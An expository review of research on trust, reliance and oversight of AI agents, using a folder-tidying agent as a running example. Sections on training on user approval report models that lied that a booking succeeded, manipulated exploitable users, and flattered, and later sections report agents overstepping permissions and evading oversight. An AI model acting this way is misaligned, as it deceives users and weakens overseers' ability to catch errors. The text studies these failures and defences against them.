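*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the agent can do. This match should hold for each kind of task. For example, a user might rightly trust the folder agent to find identical files but not to judge which copies colleagues still need.

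*Over-reliance* means relying on the agent when it is wrong or unsuitable, and *under-reliance* means rejecting help that would have been good. Lee and See call these misuse and disuse.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. A user in a hurry may accept a proposal they don't trust, and a user who says they trust the agent may still check every file. Researchers can measure reliance by recording which proposals people accept and comparing those decisions with the right answers. The table shows four imaginary users who each receive 100 proposals, 90 right and 10 wrong.

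| User's behaviour | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| Checks carefully | 86 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 94 |
| Accepts 88 proposals at random | 79 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 80 |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 45 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 55 |

The careful user and the random user both accept 88 proposals, and both might truthfully say that they trust the agent most of the time. We have to separate the right proposals from the wrong ones to see that only the careful user can tell when the agent is mistaken.

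If an agent is usually right, a trial may contain too few mistakes to measure over-reliance. At an error rate of 1%, 40 people who each receive ten proposals will see about four mistakes between them. Researchers can add deliberate mistakes, using copies of files so that nobody loses anything. But if they add too many, participants will notice that the agent is unreliable and become more careful than ordinary users.

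Users who agree with the agent aren't always relying on it either, because they might have made the same choice alone. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by recording the person's own answer first. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. It estimates that working with GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of tasks and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. But answering alone first may make people think harder than they normally would.

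Riedl and Weidmann also reanalyse an experiment in which 1,621 people received advice with explanations from an AI but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it, which is strong behavioural evidence of over-reliance. Overall, the advice gave people only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have had by always knowing whether to follow the AI's answer or their own.

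### A robot that adapts to a person's priorities

An agent might earn more trust by learning what matters to its user. Researchers led by Shreyas Bhat at the University of Michigan tested this idea in two experiments with a total of 54 students, using a simulated search for gunmen (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*).

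Each participant guided a soldier through 40 buildings. At each one, a drone estimated the danger and a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protected the soldier but took about 15 seconds to deploy. Without it, the soldier lost 5 points of health if there was a gunman inside. The participant made the final decision, then rated their trust in the robot.

The robot represents a person's priorities with a weight w between 0 and 1:

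reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

The researchers compared three versions of the robot. The *non-learner* assumed that the person shared its priorities. The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the person's priorities and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The *adaptive learner* adopted its estimate of the person's priorities as its own. Every participant completed one mission with each version.

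To estimate w, the robot assumes that a person follows its recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, t. Otherwise, they choose for themselves according to the noisy-rational model. If q is the probability that they would choose the recommended action for themselves, then

probability of following the recommendation = t + (1 − t) × q

Under this model, an agent learns little about what a trusting person wants when they agree with it, so it has little chance to discover that it is wrong about a user who accepts almost everything. Suppose t = 0.8, and q is 0.9 for someone who puts safety first and 0.1 for someone who puts speed first. If the robot recommends the vehicle, the safety-minded person agrees 98% of the time and the speed-minded person 82%. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the person puts safety first by only 1.2, while a refusal multiplies the odds that they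 put speed first by 9.

In the first experiment, the robot started with a good estimate of w, based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, it started by treating every value of w as equally likely. The table compares the non-learner with the adaptive learner. Measures in bold differed significantly among the three versions.

| Measure | Good estimate: non-learner | Good estimate: adaptive | No estimate: non-learner | No estimate: adaptive |
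|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | **0.42** | **0.65** |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | **28.2** | **35.6** |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | **4.34** | **3.70** | **2.16** | **3.58** |
| Workload (lower is better) | 36.9 | 39.0 | **38.2** | **31.1** |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Adapting to the person's priorities helped considerably when the robot started without a good estimate of them. In the second experiment, people trusted a robot that learned their priorities but didn't act on them little more than one that didn't learn them, with average trust scores of 0.45 and 0.42.

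When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting brought no measurable benefit, and people said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot. People also trusted all three versions in the first experiment more than the adaptive robot in the second. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a good starting estimate is at least as valuable as adapting. A good estimate may be harder to make for a product with many kinds of users than for students at one university.

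Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the university's article about the research, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, says that adaptation improved it. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which also covers the second experiment, suggests that participants usually had enough information to decide without the robot. They probably made similar choices with all three versions, and the adaptive robot learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. The fact that they followed more of its recommendations is therefore weak evidence that they relied on it. The experiment also couldn't show whether they would have rejected a bad recommendation from a robot they had come to trust.

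Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations, in which mismatched priorities damaged trust mainly when danger was common. Matching a very cautious person's priorities could also lower trust, because the simulated people judged each recommendation by how it turned out. Suppose 30% of buildings are dangerous, the robot has no other information, and losing health and losing time each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting. For a person with w = 0.9, going in without the vehicle has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7, while using it has a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The robot should therefore recommend the vehicle every time, but in 70% of buildings the person will find no danger and conclude that the robot wasted their time.

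The learning method assumes that a person's priorities stay the same, which may not be true. In the University of Michigan article's example, someone who is running out of time may start taking more risks. The researchers planned to remove this assumption next. Until then, the robot would mistake a late change of priorities for a few odd choices.

### When people and AI do better together

An agent can improve a person's results even when the two together do worse than the agent would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

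Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By this measure, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better lone performer's results.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
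|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | 0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. In identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

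Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself as new studies appear. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results for which the AI was also tested alone). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

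Splitting the work may help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two working alone). The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The *AutoAnalysis* result is a correlation across studies, and the tasks that researchers choose to divide may differ in other ways.

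In some recent trials, people working with AI did better than either did alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model and a standard planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with only the algorithm. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, which suggests conversation can help in ways that one-way advice doesn't.

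Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. A small trial could therefore favour one agent because its users happen to be better at working with AI. Having each person try every agent reduces this problem.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far behind the models people use now. As AI improves, it will do better than people alone on more tasks, and in the 2024 results, adding a person lowered performance on such tasks. But these comparisons need tasks that the AI can do without the person, and an agent can't reliably tidy a shared folder on its own if only the user knows which files matter. The meta-analyses are therefore more relevant to decisions with a known right answer, such as whether two files are identical, than to decisions that depend on what the user wants.

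### Does showing uncertainty improve trust?

Showing how sure an agent is should help people judge when to trust it, as long as the agent is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of the folder agent's 100 proposals are wrong, and it marks 20 proposals as uncertain. If eight of the wrong proposals are among those 20, a user who checks only the marked ones catches eight mistakes. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, the user catches only about two, and may be less careful with the other 80 proposals because the agent seemed sure of them.

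The evidence that showing people an AI's confidence helps them is weak. The 2024 meta-analysis found that it made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. That result concerns performance, not trust, and it averages over accurate and inaccurate confidence scores, so accurate scores could still help. But developers shouldn't assume that displaying a percentage will make people rely on the agent more wisely.

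Feedback may matter more than the display. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In studies that provided AI explanations and told people whether their decisions had been right, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. In studies that provided explanations without this feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. Perhaps people need to see how often a convincing explanation turns out to be wrong. The comparison is between different studies and concerns explanations, so it only indirectly supports showing uncertainty together with feedback.

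A direct test would randomly assign users to an agent that shows its uncertainty or to one that doesn't, with both agents making the same proposals, including the same mistakes. If the display helps users judge which proposals to trust, those who see it should accept fewer wrong proposals without rejecting more right ones. If they reject more right and wrong proposals alike, the display has only made them more cautious.

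### Does an adaptive agent stay predictable?

An agent that adapts to its user may become harder for that user to predict. For example, a user may have learned that the folder agent always archives duplicates. After watching the user delete several, the agent starts deleting duplicates itself. The user may want this but doesn't expect it, and may not discover that a file is missing from the archive until it's too late to recover it.

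The Michigan experiments gave mixed results. When the robot started with a good estimate of people's priorities, people were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the robot seem less predictable, but they didn't measure predictability. When the robot started without a good estimate, people were more willing to rely on the adaptive version. The adaptive version may have been easier to predict in that case, since people could guess its recommendation by asking themselves what they would do.

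Language-model agents can also change for reasons unrelated to the user's behaviour. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that updates, new tools, stored memories and personalisation can change how an agent acts, sometimes without the user noticing. Trust that was well calibrated last month may then be too high or too low. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

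Researchers could measure predictability by pausing the agent before some of its actions and asking the user what it will do next. They could compare an adaptive agent with a fixed one at the start of the trial, after several weeks and after an update. The adaptive agent would pass if users predicted its actions about as accurately as the fixed agent's throughout the trial, including just after the adaptive agent had changed its behaviour.

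Few trials last long enough for such a test. The US National Academies reviewed human-AI teaming in 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use, but many basic questions about long-term teamwork remain open. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists building trust, resolving conflicts and sustaining good performance among the topics that need more research. Vaccaro and colleagues say their combined results can't show how working with AI affects people's learning or whether they keep their skills. A user who has let an agent manage a folder for a year may no longer know the files well enough to notice when it deletes the wrong one.

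## Running the agent after release

Because an agent gets no score after release, its developers have to judge it by what users do. This evidence is harder to interpret than test results because users adapt to the agent. Someone who has twice restored a file the agent moved may give up and work in another folder, and then they look like a satisfied user. Failures too rare to appear in testing can also happen every day once enough people use the agent. Finally, users' objectives can change. A person who wanted every draft kept during a project may want most of them removed once it ends.

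When what a user wants changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent can adapt by giving old evidence less weight, much as TALENTS does when its partner switches strategy. The right response is less clear when the agent's own actions change what the user wants.

### When the agent can change what a person wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to the agent's actions. "Serve the person's objective" can then mean several things, because the same person may judge an action differently before and after the change.

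Suppose a user of the shared folder at first wants every file kept. Each month for two months, the agent can leave the duplicates alone, archive them or delete them. Once it archives or deletes some, the user gets used to a tidier folder and prefers it from then on. The table gives made-up monthly rewards.

| Action | Reward under the initial preferences | Reward under the changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
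| Leave the duplicates | 5 | 0 |
| Archive them | 3 | 9 |
| Delete them | −10 | 12 |

The agent could score both months by what the user wanted at the start (initial preferences), each month by what the user wants as that month begins (current preferences), or both months by what the user wants at the end (final preferences). Bold marks the best score among all nine possible plans.

| Plan for the two months | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
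|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, then leave | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Archive, then delete | −7 | **15** | 21 |
| Delete, then delete | −20 | 2 | **24** |

In the first month, the agent should therefore leave the duplicates, archive them or delete them, depending on the reading.

Serving final preferences gives the agent the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores any objections they had before their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues compare this approach to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by persuading them that the reply was good.

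Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closer to serving current preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it changes his preferences, so each later exposure scores 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

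Serving people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even though it seems safer. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would pull him back whenever he began to lose interest. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An agent that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life.

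Planning less far ahead helps prevent some kinds of influence. An agent that looked only one month ahead and served current preferences would leave the duplicates alone. But a short-sighted system chooses clickbait because it attracts users immediately, ignoring the later loss of trust that leads a far-sighted system to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Under the most cautious objective, the agent may act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the agent had done nothing. In the folder example, the agent would have to leave the duplicates. But if the initial user valued archiving at 5 instead of 3, the agent could archive in both months, because neither version of the user would be worse off.

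Developers can't tell from the rewards alone whether a change of preference is legitimate. The user may have learned from the archive that they never missed the old files, or the agent may have hidden colleagues' complaints about missing files. The reward table is the same in both cases, so developers have to decide which kinds of influence to allow.

### Training on users' approval

Developers could replace the missing reward with users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on ratings of its own conversations.

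In one task, the model tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, users discussed personal problems, and some of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (inappropriately agreeing with or flattering users).

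Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made them exploitable.

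A milder version of the problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

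The update had also passed its checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

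In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written for them. A thumbs-up can therefore reflect what a user prefers at the time but not what they prefer later. But people choose which conversations to rate, and the study can't show that their ratings caused the assistant's behaviour.

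Newer evidence suggests that people prefer flattery less strongly than these cases imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human judgements about pairs of replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets. These differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

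Personalisation had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, but the result is relevant to any agent that remembers its user. An agent that infers someone's objective builds up a similar profile, so developers should test it with its memory filled in as well as empty.

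### Whether there is a fixed objective to infer

Two papers that first appeared in December 2025 question whether people have the kind of objective that an assistance game assumes. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal description of human values can keep a highly autonomous AI aligned. He combines three arguments:

- A record of what people chose doesn't establish what they ought to value. The same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding.
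- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single reward function can rank every outcome correctly.
- AI changes the world for which its developers described those values. "Consent" may mean something different once a user has come to trust an assistant that was trained in a way that rewards winning trust.

Spizzirri includes assistance games in this criticism, because they assume that a person has a utility function and only its details are unknown. He objects to specifications that can no longer change, but accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited, supervised tools, which would probably include an agent that tidies one folder. A fixed specification would be much riskier for an agent that manages someone's money and correspondence for years.

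Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person may be unable to rank two options. For example, a user may be unable to rank a tidy folder against a complete record of a project. If forced to choose, they may pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. An agent that assumes everyone can rank every pair of options will treat the reversal as a mistake.

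The agent may also mistake a user who can't compare two options for one who is nearly indifferent between them. It would then choose without asking, because it would expect an answer to be of almost no use. A small bonus, such as a little extra disk space, would settle the choice for an indifferent user, but it may not settle it for a user who can't compare a tidy folder with a complete record.

Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but enlarge the set of preferences the agent considers. They prove that when people make mistakes, an agent will remain under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what people want. Extending the result to options that people can't compare requires a model that allows for incomplete preferences. An agent with such a model could recognise a choice that the user should make and return it to them.

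This reply answers the objection about the lack of a common scale better than it answers the other two. Spizzirri points out that an agent with several incomparable goals must still choose one action, and that referring every decision to a person becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. A richer model also doesn't settle whether the initial, current or final preferences should count. The approach looks most promising where difficult choices are rare enough for the user to make them.

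### Limiting the harm from a misreading

An agent will sometimes misread its user, so developers also need to limit the harm a misreading can cause. In October 2026, ABC News reported cases disclosed by OpenAI in which agents treated routine instructions as broader permission than intended.

**Staged release** gives developers a chance to find problems while few people are exposed to them. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which its coding agent makes its own permission decisions while safeguards check its actions. Anthropic offered the setting as a preview on one type of account in March 2026 and to all users in July. In August, it became the default for new sessions on most plans. The GPT-4o case shows that a small trial doesn't help if its measures don't detect the problem. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about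 behaviour even when the metrics are good.

**Narrow permissions** still work when the agent is confident and wrong. The folder agent needs access to one folder and doesn't need to send email. A sandbox isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because developers have to configure each new capability.

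**Reversible actions** leave time to correct a misreading, and most actions by current agents may already be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context.

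**Confirmation** works badly when the agent asks about everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request per session concealed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, agrees that constant approval requests are unsafe but points out that the automatic check still missed 11%.

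An agent could ask the user only about actions that are hard to undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the user would see eight requests in 1,000 actions. People would probably read eight requests more carefully than 1,000, although the experiment didn't test this.

**Tracing an action back to the request** can catch a misreading before it does harm. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, present ProvenanceGuard, which checks any action that would change something outside the agent. It uses a language model to answer three questions:

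1. Does this tool help with the task? If the user asked to request $30 from someone, a tool that sends money does not.
2. Do details such as the amount and recipient come from the request or from something the agent has since found?
3. Does the available information support only one action? If the user said "handle it" and the agent could either pay or decline, it should ask.

For the third question, the language model's input leaves out the agent's proposed action, so the model can't simply justify that action. In the folder example, "clean up" could mean either archiving or deleting, so the check should stop a deletion until the user explains which they meant.

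The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a language model directly whether an action was misaligned. The figures are averages over 11 language models.

| Measure | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful office runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
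| Properly aligned runs interrupted | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The last row covers only 34 runs, too few to show whether ProvenanceGuard causes more unnecessary interruptions. ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan for the task, so it may approve an action that fits a mistaken plan. It also doesn't check text the agent writes, such as the body of an email.

### How often agents stop and users step in

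Anthropic has published the most detailed data on how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

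Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and start watching for problems instead. That explanation fits the data, but people who found the agent unhelpful may have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would also change the averages.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows common reasons why users interrupted and why Claude Code stopped, as classified by Claude in samples of 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

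| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
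| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. They also come from one company's product, which people use mainly for programming.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. When an automatic check blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. The 7% figure counts chats rather than turns, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

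### Using corrections to find misread objectives

A rise in interruptions doesn't always mean that an agent is getting worse. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More experienced customers interrupted the agent more often, and some interruptions meant only that the user had enough help. Developers therefore need to record how often users interrupt, what they change, and why.

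A low overall restore rate can hide an objective the agent is missing. Suppose the folder agent deletes 10,000 files and users restore 200 of them, or 2%. If 300 of the deleted files had links from colleagues' documents and users restored 120 of those, the rate is 40% for linked files and about 0.8% for the rest. This difference points to objective C (keep linked copies), which the agent couldn't learn by itself. Developers who notice the difference can add that objective.

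Timing can help show whether the agent misread the user or the user later changed their mind. A user who restores a deleted file within a minute probably never wanted it deleted. A user who restores it six months later may have a new use for it, or may have only just noticed it was gone. Asking a short question after some restorations could distinguish these cases, but it would interrupt the user again.

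The log will miss mistakes that users don't notice. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through more than 86% of the dangerous commands, so a record of their refusals would have contained fewer than one in seven of them. Developers can estimate what is missing by asking a random sample of users to review a few of the agent's actions.

Training the agent simply to receive fewer corrections would be risky. Like the booking model that hid its errors, the folder agent could reduce restorations by not telling users what it had deleted. Random reviews would help expose this, because users would see the deletions even if the agent hadn't mentioned them.
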